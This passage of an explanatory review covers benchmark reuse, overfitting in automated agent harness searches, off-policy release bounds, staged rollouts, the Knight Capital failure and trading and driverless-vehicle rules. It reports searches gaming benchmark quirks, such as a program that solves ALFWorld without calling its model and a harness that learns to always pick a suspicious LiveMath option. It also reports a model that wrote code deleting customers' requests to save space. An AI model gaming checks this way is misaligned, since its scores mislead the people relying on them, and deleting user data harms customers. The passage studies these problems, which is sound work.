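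The reassuring results also depend on large holdouts. The eight validation sets had at least 5,000 examples each, so the standard error of a measured accuracy was 0.7 points or less. With the 40 problems in ZayxShawn's experiment, the standard error can reach 8 points, so an edit can easily appear to help by chance.

More detailed feedback also makes reuse riskier. A benchmark may report separate results for mathematics, coding and safety, or for accuracy and cost. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that many more candidates can then be the best in some respect. Each record in a single ranking makes the next one harder to achieve, but when there are ten criteria, a mediocre candidate may still set a record for some combination of them, and each such record reveals something about the holdout.

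Researchers tried a version of the coin-flip attack on four benchmarks for language models. Each submission sent every question to one of two existing models at random, and a final submission combined these choices by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final submission ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of attempts on average. The rate rose to 95% when the leaderboard instead showed the results on each task for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

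The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Most human teams would make far fewer, but an automated search could make that many. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. A team can reduce the risk by giving its search detailed results on development tasks but only a yes or no from the holdout.

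## Whether improvements found by agent search carry over to new tasks

*Self-Harness* used harness evolution, a search in which a language model edits an agent's prompts, tools and code to raise the agent's score on a set of search tasks. Reported gains are often large. *HarnessX* (2026) reports an average gain of 14.5 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. But a team that wants to use the new harness needs it to do better on tasks that weren't part of the search, and experimental results differ on how often it does.

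### A useful edit and a test quirk

One search in *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) produced a useful edit and a useless one. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and had to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. One edit warned the agent when a command had not changed any file, so that it wouldn't submit a repair it had never made. That should help with almost any programming job. Another edit told the agent to trim its repair if it had added 12 lines or deleted eight, because successful repairs in the search tasks were usually short. On another project, this rule could spoil a correct repair that needs 40 lines.

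A specific rule can still be a good one. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes automatic prompt searches for contract review and asks whether a rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. A limit on contract length would still be correct if it came from a professional standard, but might not be if the search had inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed it. Both rules can have the same wording, so a reviewer has to know where a rule came from.

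### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues' method, Harness-Delta Attribution, divides the gain on the search tasks into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder. It uses four scores:

- S₀ is the score of the starting harness.
- S₁ is the score of the evolved harness.
- Sₙ is the score of the evolved harness after an AI agent, checked by a person, has switched off the shortcuts it found.
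- S꜀ is the score of the starting harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses.

The three parts are then

overfitting = S₁ − Sₙ

extra computation = S꜀ − S₀

remainder = Sₙ − S꜀

and they add up to the whole gain, S₁ − S₀. In the Qwen3-4B search, the percentages imply that the evolved harness solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the starting one. Switching off the rule about short repairs lost three of the 13. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls, so the researchers gave the starting harness three attempts per task instead of two, and it solved three more. The remaining seven came from edits such as the warning about unchanged files.

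Equal computing budgets matter because more attempts raise a score even if the harness is no better. On CREATE, a benchmark that rewards many different valid answers, the evolved harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 model calls per question. With the same budget, the starting harness achieved 49% of the evolved harness's gain. With another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting harness scored higher than the evolved one. Extra calls may be worth paying for in live use, but a team can add them without running a search.

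Ding and colleagues studied 25 combinations of 11 models, three search methods and four benchmarks. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%, leaving 32% explained by neither.

These averages depend heavily on the benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 gains came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. For the smallest model on ALFWorld, the search produced a 503-line program with a table of where to look for 47 household objects. The program solved every search task without calling the language model. In 21 of the 35 LiveMath search questions, one option was that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was always right, and all three search methods learned to pick it. On SWE-bench, by contrast, the remainder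 averaged 90% over five searches.

A large remainder doesn't show that a gain will carry over to new tasks. Two of those five searches had a remainder of 100%, yet their harnesses did worse than the starting ones on new tasks. The method has no separate term for luck, and selection bias involves no shortcut to switch off, so its effect is counted in the remainder. Ding and colleagues therefore call the remainder an upper limit on general improvement.

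The overfitting figure is reported as a lower limit because the audit can miss shortcuts. The figure also depends on judgment about what counts as overfitting. For example, the ALFWorld harnesses contained rules such as heating food in the microwave, and the audit counted these as overfitting even though they hold in most kitchens.

### No average gain on 34 new tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a published search method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the best harness and 34 for the final test. The starting harness gave the model little more than a shell.

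On the 34 test tasks, the average success rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs per task, the gain and the loss each amount to about one run in 68. Doubling the number of search rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help either.

The result does not rule out a modest gain. If the old and new harnesses had different outcomes on a fifth of the runs, the 95% error bar on the average change would be about ±6 points, and wider if the models tend to fail on the same tasks. Choosing the harness by its score on ten tasks is also unreliable, because one task changes that score by ten points.

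In a separate experiment on all 89 tasks, Wang and colleagues compared the search with repeated attempts using the starting harness. Each method had five attempts per task, and the benchmark's tests showed which attempts succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded on 82.0% of tasks with the starting harness, compared with 79.0% with a newly edited harness in each round. The search's apparent progress over several rounds was therefore no more than repeated attempts would produce.

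A live agent usually has no such tests to identify the right attempt. When the model had to choose among its own five attempts, it succeeded on 72.3% of tasks with the starting harness. The last harness from a search without test results achieved 67.4%, slightly less than the 68.2% for a single attempt with the starting harness. This comparison divides all the compute used in the search among a few tasks. If a harness carried over to thousands of new tasks, that compute would be spread across them, whereas repeated sampling uses extra compute on every task.

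The edits were mostly sensible. When the search adapted a harness to one task at a time, it often recorded facts about that task, such as which version of a program to install. A capable agent could usually discover these facts during a single attempt, so recording them saved time but helped solve few of the hard tasks.

### Searches whose gains carried over

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found gains on held-out tasks in all seven benchmarks tested. Claude Opus 4.8 edited the harness of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. Each candidate harness first ran on a sample of the search tasks, where it had to complete the runs, use its new code, and beat its parent by at least 1.96 standard errors. Candidates that passed then ran on all the search tasks, and the researchers tested only the final winner on the held-out tasks.

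The gains on held-out tasks ranged from 5.1 to 15.4 points, and six of the seven were statistically significant. The exception was SWE-bench, with a gain of 5.1 points on only 26 tasks. The screening seems to have made the search more efficient without improving the harness it finally picked. Without the significance test, the search on one benchmark picked an equally good harness, but it kept two useless ones as parents and ran until it reached its limit on rounds.

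Much of the improvement came from fixing one fault, which was that Qwen3.6-27B often used up its whole reasoning allowance and returned an empty answer. The evolved harness turned off extended reasoning only after this happened. On a coding benchmark, giving the starting harness 16 times as many tokens didn't reproduce the gain, which suggests that extra computation wasn't the main cause. With three attempts each, the evolved harness also solved more held-out tasks than the starting one on every benchmark, but this comparison didn't control for total computation per task.

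HarnessBank also beat two other search methods, but according to the paper, those methods used Qwen as their editor. HarnessBank used Claude, a more capable model, which may explain part of the difference. *Raven* (2026), from the same company, reports the same HarnessBank results again, so it is not a replication.

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) used a much larger test. Its method searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and was tested on the other 450. It rejected any edit that named a particular task, test or piece of project code. GPT-5.4's success rate on the unseen tasks rose from 51.6% to 60.4%. AHE, the method that gained nothing on Terminal-Bench, reached 54.7%. If two harnesses have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 8.8-point gain.

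The search score alone is misleading, as one intermediate version shows. With only the ban on task-specific edits, the harness scored 62% on the search tasks and 58.4% on the unseen ones. When the researchers also asked the agent what had hindered it and used its answers to guide the edits, the search score rose to 66% but the unseen score fell to 55.8%. The final version, which edited instructions and code separately and merged the useful changes, also scored 66% on the search tasks and raised the unseen score to 60.4%. The same harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the unseen tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

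A search can also draw its tasks from several fields, which reduces the gain from an edit that suits only one of them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) used 60 tasks from each of five benchmarks and tested the results on other tasks from the same five. Two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained 5.3 and 5.0 points, with 95% intervals above zero. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, with an interval that included zero. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points. It had written code that deleted old messages, including customers' requests, to save space. When runs became longer, it wrongly attributed the extra length to useless repetition and deleted even more.

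Xu repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol search three times, and the final scores were within a point of each other. Most of the other searches described here have only one reported run for each setting, so chance could affect their results.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

| Search | Search tasks | Held-out tasks | Change on held-out tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45, plus 10 for selection | 34 | 0.0 on average |
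| AHE, SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 450 | +3.1 |
| HarnessCompass, SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 450 | +8.8 |
| HarnessBank, SWE-bench | 101 | 26 | +5.1 |
| HarnessBank, six other benchmarks | varies | varies | +9.2 to +15.4 |
| Five benchmarks at once, four models | 60 from each | 29 to 100 from each | +5.3, +5.0, +1.9, −9.2 |

The two results for AHE are compatible, because a gain of 3.1 points on 450 tasks is only slightly more than one standard error. HarnessCompass did better than AHE with the same model and tasks, so how a search restricts and combines its edits probably matters.

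The starting point also matters. A search can produce a large, lasting gain when one fault that the harness can fix causes many failures. On five of HarnessBank's benchmarks, a single type of failure accounted for 49% to 88% of failures. Zhang and colleagues began with only a shell and turned off the model's extended reasoning, which left plenty of room for improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that a shell is enough for most of the solvable tasks in Terminal-Bench, and that the remaining ones require better reasoning.

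Rewriting the harness helped much more in experiments on unfamiliar computer games. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 when it could write its own tools and notes, compared with 43.3 when its harness stayed fixed. But it adapted the harness to each game separately, so this experiment doesn't test whether an improvement carries over to other games.

Room for improvement can't explain everything, because Xu's searches also included Terminal-Bench 2.1 and began with little more than a shell. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on that benchmark rose from 66.7% to 84.7%, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of its average gain. Xu also used newer models and 300 search tasks from five fields, while the other study used 45 from one field. Any of these differences could be responsible. Chance could be too, because the two studies tested on only 29 and 34 Terminal-Bench tasks.

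The ability of the model editing the harness may also matter. HarnessBank used a strong model to repair a weaker one's harness, while Xu's models edited their own. The positive evidence still has a gap, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xu compared the evolved harness with repeated attempts using the same computing budget.

To reduce the problem of unresponsive benchmarks, *Evo-Bench* (2026) keeps a task only if harnesses that do well on the other tasks also tend to do better on that one. This makes it easier to tell good searches from bad ones, but the gains on these tasks will probably be larger than on an ordinary mix of tasks.

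### Holdouts of four to 19 cases

Teams with their own specialised agents often have far fewer tasks than these benchmarks. Wahi's largest collection had 100 cases, with 81 used for the search and 19 held out. After one search, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the search cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi considers it unlikely that such similar gains were a coincidence.

But a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more passes. Even if no case got worse, so that only two outcomes differed, a change with no real effect would make both of them improvements a quarter of the time. The match between the two percentages adds little evidence, because the held-out score can only move in steps of 5.3 points. Wahi also reports that rerunning an unchanged set typically moved the result by up to one case.

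Wahi's other holdouts had only four to eight cases, so one case moves the score by 12 to 25 points. Wahi calls such a score "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement". To pass a sign test at the 5% level, a new version needs at least five wins even if it has no losses, because four wins out of four would occur by chance one time in 16. A holdout of four cases therefore can't confirm an improvement. The smallest gain that could pass is 63 points with eight cases and 26 points with 19. Repeated use of the same cases raises the requirement further, as REUSE does. Running each case several times reduces the agent's random variation but doesn't make the cases more representative.

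Small sets are just as risky for tuning an AI grader. Wahi's team adjusted one until it agreed with the reference scores on 80% of 15 software directories. Across all 54 directories, it agreed on 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 the team hadn't used for tuning. Another model had supplied the reference scores for those 39, so differences in the labels may explain some of the drop.

### New tasks of the same kind and real use

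Even a large holdout can contain the same quirks as the search tasks. The suspicious option in LiveMath appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was again always right. With its evolved harness, the smallest model got all 53 correct but only 22 of the other 71. Its gain on unseen questions would disappear on a test without that option. The ALFWorld program that never called its model solved 93.3% of held-out games, although these included chore types and a room that were absent from the search tasks. The model that wrote the program may already have known the benchmark.

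HarnessCompass's 450 unseen tasks come from the same 12 Python projects as its search tasks, and nearly half of all 500 tasks concern Django. Results on the unseen tasks are good evidence that improvements carry over to new bugs in those projects, but weaker evidence that they carry over to a company's private code in another language. *Harmony Harness* (2026) measures the effect of such differences directly with two holdouts, one similar to the search tasks and one deliberately different. On a benchmark of secure programming, its harness scored 86.7% on the similar tasks and 66.7% on the different ones, with only 30 tasks in each group. The different tasks may have been harder, so the gain over the starting harness on each group is more informative than the scores.

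Xu tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average gain was 12.5 points, but nearly all of it came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, where the success rate rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness had crashed on 65 BrowseComp-Plus tasks because searches returned more text than the model could accept. The evolved harness shortened long outputs and solved 57 of the 65. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero. A team could expect a similar benefit if its agent has the same fault, but Codex, OpenAI's own harness, already scored 93% on BrowseComp-Plus.

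In real use, the mix of tasks changes, and live customers may behave differently from simulated ones. An edit made for new tasks can hurt performance on old ones. When Xu continued the GPT-5.6 Sol search on a sixth benchmark, the score on GAIA2, one of the original five, fell from 47 to 38. The last update had added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible. The search had rerun 20 old tasks to guard against such damage, but none belonged to that category.

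## Moving from simulation to live use in stages

A strategy that passes every test in simulation can still fail in use, so careful teams hand over live decisions gradually. They usually start by replaying the strategy on data they did not use to develop it. They then do a shadow run, in which the strategy makes decisions that nobody carries out. After that they run a small live trial, and finally they expand the strategy's use in steps. The team should write down the rule for passing each stage before the stage begins, because people who have seen a promising result can usually find a reason to continue.

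Replaying a strategy on records that the search never used can reveal that it scored well only by luck, but it cannot detect errors that these records share with the records used in the search, or show how customers would react to the strategy. The rule for this stage should specify the records, the score to beat and the number of tests allowed, ideally one.

### Reweighting logged decisions

Logs contain only the outcomes of actions that someone actually took. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, showed how to use them to judge a new strategy, provided that the incumbent sometimes varied its actions at random and the log records the probabilities. Each logged outcome gets a weight:

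w = (probability of the action under the new strategy) / (its probability under the old one)

The average of the weighted outcomes estimates the new strategy's value before anyone has run it. The method calculates a lower bound that the true value should exceed with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It releases the new strategy only if this bound exceeds a baseline, usually the current strategy's performance.

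Suppose a website shows offer A to 80% of its visitors and offer B to the rest, at random. A new strategy would reverse these proportions. The log covers 1,000 visitors:

| Offer | Visitors | Purchases | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The incumbent sold to 12% of visitors. The estimate for the new strategy is (80 × 0.25 + 40 × 4) / 1,000, or 18%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% lower bound from a one-sided t-test is 13.9%, which is above the incumbent's 12%, so the website can release the new strategy.

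Now suppose the incumbent had shown B to only 1% of visitors, so that ten people saw it and two bought. B's weight rises to 80. The estimate is still 18%, but each purchase of B now contributes eight percentage points, so one fewer purchase would have cut the estimate to 10%. The standard error is 11 points, and the lower bound falls below zero. The new strategy is as good as before, but the log contains too little data on B to confirm it. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) identifies the same weakness when the old strategy's probabilities are small.

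If the incumbent never showed B, the estimate would include only purchases of A and drop to about 2%. Thomas and colleagues scale outcomes so that the worst possible one is zero, so the method treats an action missing from the log as having the worst outcome and keeps the incumbent. Long tasks are also a problem because the method multiplies the ratios for all the decisions in a run. If the new strategy is twice as likely as the incumbent to take each of ten logged actions, that run has a weight of 1,024.

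The researchers used a fifth of the log to choose one candidate and the rest to test it, so that they didn't select and test on the same data. They tried three ways of calculating the bound. In a standard problem where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the method approved an improvement after 900 recorded runs using the most cautious bound. In a version that kept collecting data with each improved strategy, as few as 50 runs were enough when the bound was calculated with a bootstrap, which resamples the log. On the hill problem, fewer than 0.6% of approvals were wrong, compared with the permitted 5%. No approvals were wrong in a simple grid world or in a marketing test built on a large company's data.

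The 5% limit applies to each round separately. The original paper stated that the chance of at least one bad release over many rounds was at most twice the limit for one round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to at most k times the limit for k rounds. At 5% per round, the corrected bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so it no longer limits the risk.

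*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) puts the lower bound on the improvement itself. In the first website example, that bound is 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 from subtracting the incumbent's 12% from 13.9%. It is higher because some of the luck affects both strategies and cancels out. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes how to avoid large weights by departing from the incumbent only where there is enough data. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the release rule to driving policies.

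All these methods assume that the world stays as it was when the log was made. The website's log contains real customers' responses to B, which simulated responses can't fully replace, but it doesn't show how customers will respond after seeing B every week for a year.

### Shadow running

During a shadow run, which traders call paper trading, the strategy receives live data and logs its decisions while the incumbent stays in control. As in live trading arenas, information from the future can't leak in because it doesn't exist yet. If the shop's rule relies on stock figures that staff correct after closing, the shadow run will show that the corrected figures aren't available at five o'clock. It will also reveal late data, crashes and decisions that take too long.

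A useful check is to run the simulator afterwards on the same days and compare its decisions with the logged ones. With the same inputs and random seeds, the decisions should be identical, so any difference points to a leak, a delay or a programming error. This check may need only days of data because it doesn't measure profit.

A shadow run can't show what a strategy's decisions would have caused, because they are never carried out. A paper trader has to assume a price for every order, and a shop's customers never see the discount the strategy chose. A customer-service agent can usefully draft only the first reply, because the customer then responds to the incumbent's reply instead of the draft.

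To pass this stage, a strategy might have to run for twenty days with no unexplained differences from the simulator and no decision slower than two seconds. A profit target would add little, since the profit depends partly on assumed prices.

### A small live trial

In a small live trial, the strategy's decisions have real consequences but limited potential for harm. The shop could pick two of its twenty branches at random for the new rule and compare them with the others. Without that comparison, a warm month could make a useless rule look good. The trial shows whether customers buy the discounted bread, what trades really cost, or how a robot's motors behave under load. Pairing the real trials with simulated ones also helps correct the simulator's estimates.

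Such a trial can't show what happens at full scale or how customers and rivals will adapt over several years. Before it starts, the team should decide how long it will run, how much improvement would justify expanding it, how large a loss is acceptable, and who can stop it.

A loss limit caps losses but is a weak test of whether a strategy works. Suppose a trading strategy returns an average of 6% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 10%, and the team stops it if it is ever down 10% from the start. If returns are normally distributed, the strategy has about a 16% chance of hitting the limit in its first year. A strategy with no edge and the same volatility has about a 32% chance, so most strategies with no edge would also get through the year without being stopped.

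### How long live evidence takes

A trading strategy's t-statistic measures how many standard errors its average return lies above zero. It is roughly

t = (yearly Sharpe ratio) × √(years)

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t reaches 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 1 |

Even after those 11 years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has only an even chance of showing a t above 2. An 80% chance takes about 22 years. A live trial of a few months can therefore reveal technical faults and unexpected costs in such a strategy but can't confirm its edge. By the same formula, a 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio from one year of data is 3.9 units wide. Wang found the same median width across 26 entries on a leaderboard of trading agents.

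Frequent decisions shorten the wait if they are independent. Suppose a strategy's average profit per trade is 1% of the standard deviation of that profit. It needs 40,000 independent trades to reach an expected t of 2, which takes about 159 years at one trade per day but 40 trading days at 1,000 trades per day. Gencay notes that a firm making thousands of trades a day can build up convincing evidence in months. But a thousand simultaneous bets on a rising market are closer to one bet, so they don't shorten the wait much.

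Customer-service agents can also collect evidence quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of resolved requests from 70% to 72%, a trial needs about 8,000 requests for each version. A company that receives 5,000 requests a day could collect all 16,000 in just over three days, though it should run the trial for whole weeks because weekend customers may differ.

### Checking results during a trial

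A team will want to look at the results before a trial ends, but an ordinary significance test doesn't account for early checks. When there is no real difference, a team that tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result has a 19% chance of a false positive. More frequent checks raise the chance further.

A sequential test keeps the total risk within the chosen limit. The simplest version divides the 5% among the planned checks, so each of ten checks gets 0.5%. Betting, as in the PACE gate for held-out tasks, works without a fixed number of checks. The company randomly assigns requests to the candidate or the incumbent, then pairs each request the candidate handled with a similar one the incumbent handled at about the same time. It then bets on the candidate as PACE does. A second series of bets on the incumbent can show early that the candidate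 is worse.

Loss limits and safety rules should apply immediately, without waiting for statistical significance. If an agent deletes a customer's account by mistake, the team should stop the agent and investigate after the first case.

### Rare disasters

A short trial without an accident is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. If none occurs in n independent trials, the true risk per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A delivery robot that completes 1,000 trips safely could still have a serious accident as often as once in 333 trips. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that such crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles. This figure is consistent with the lower estimate that Chakra cites. A major software update partway through would weaken the evidence from the earlier miles.

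Trading strategies that in effect sell insurance against market crashes have the same problem. Teams therefore have to create dangerous situations deliberately, in simulation or on a test track. These tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of, so the live system still needs limits on the damage it can do.

### Expansion with a way back

Expansion reveals effects that grow with scale. Suppose a trading strategy earns 0.12% per trade before its own effect on the price. Under the square-root law, buying 1% of a typical stock's daily volume raises the price by about 0.1% by the end of the order. The average extra cost is two-thirds of that, or 0.07%, so the strategy still makes money. At 4% of the volume, the average extra cost is 0.13%, and the strategy loses money. A successful trial at the smaller size could not have shown this loss directly.

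The rule for this stage should set the size of each step, the minimum time between steps and the results that would require a return to a smaller size. The team should also practise restoring the incumbent before it has to. Some effects of the new strategy can persist even after the old software is restored. For example, customers who have learned to wait for a five o'clock discount may keep waiting for a while after the shop ends it.

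### Knight Capital's failed release

In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to stock exchanges, so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. From 27 July, it installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

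The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg.

On 1 August, the new code worked correctly on seven servers, but on the eighth server Power Peg kept sending orders long after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. Knight had installed the code in stages, but all the servers began handling the new type of order on the same morning, so the code never had a small live trial.

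Knight also missed several chances to limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too.

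The SEC concluded that having someone double-check the installation could have prevented the disaster. A better backtest would not have prevented it, because the new code worked wherever Knight had installed it. Knight's system was an order router rather than a strategy found by search, but any automated strategy depends on a similar release process. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC described in a press release (2013) as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

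### Official rules for trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets requirements for firms that trade by algorithm:

- Before release, a firm must test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. These tests must run separately from the live systems, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release.
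- For the release itself, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments and trading venues, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders. The regulation's introduction calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring.
- Afterwards, the firm must review its algorithms every year and test its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. It must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, an ability known as a kill function.

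The requirement to separate testing from live systems helps prevent errors like the one that had already cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test to set its live prices. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, sets out its own version of these testing rules in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), last updated in October 2025.

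In the United States, the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to a trading venue. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for that certification.

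The European testing rules and the American rule are meant to keep a faulty system from harming the firm and the market. They do not require a firm to show that a strategy makes money, to correct a backtest for the number of trials or to run a period of paper trading. A strategy whose good backtest was pure luck could therefore meet all the requirements and still lose money.

### Simulation evidence for automated vehicles

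Rules for automated vehicles deal with simulation more directly. A United Nations forum adopted the first global framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). It includes a global technical regulation and, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a separate regulation, number 185, on approving vehicles.

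UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor and report its performance after release. A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

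The framework relies on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

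The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for judging results from simulation tools. UN rules for driver-assistance systems have an appendix on the credibility of these tools. Both sets of rules are available on EUR-Lex.

A flexible safety case suits vehicles that face very different roads, but it gives manufacturers more room to choose favourable evidence after seeing the results. Fixing thresholds before testing would reduce that risk. The evidence should also include real-world trials of the version that will go on sale, in case a search has tuned that version to the simulator's faults.
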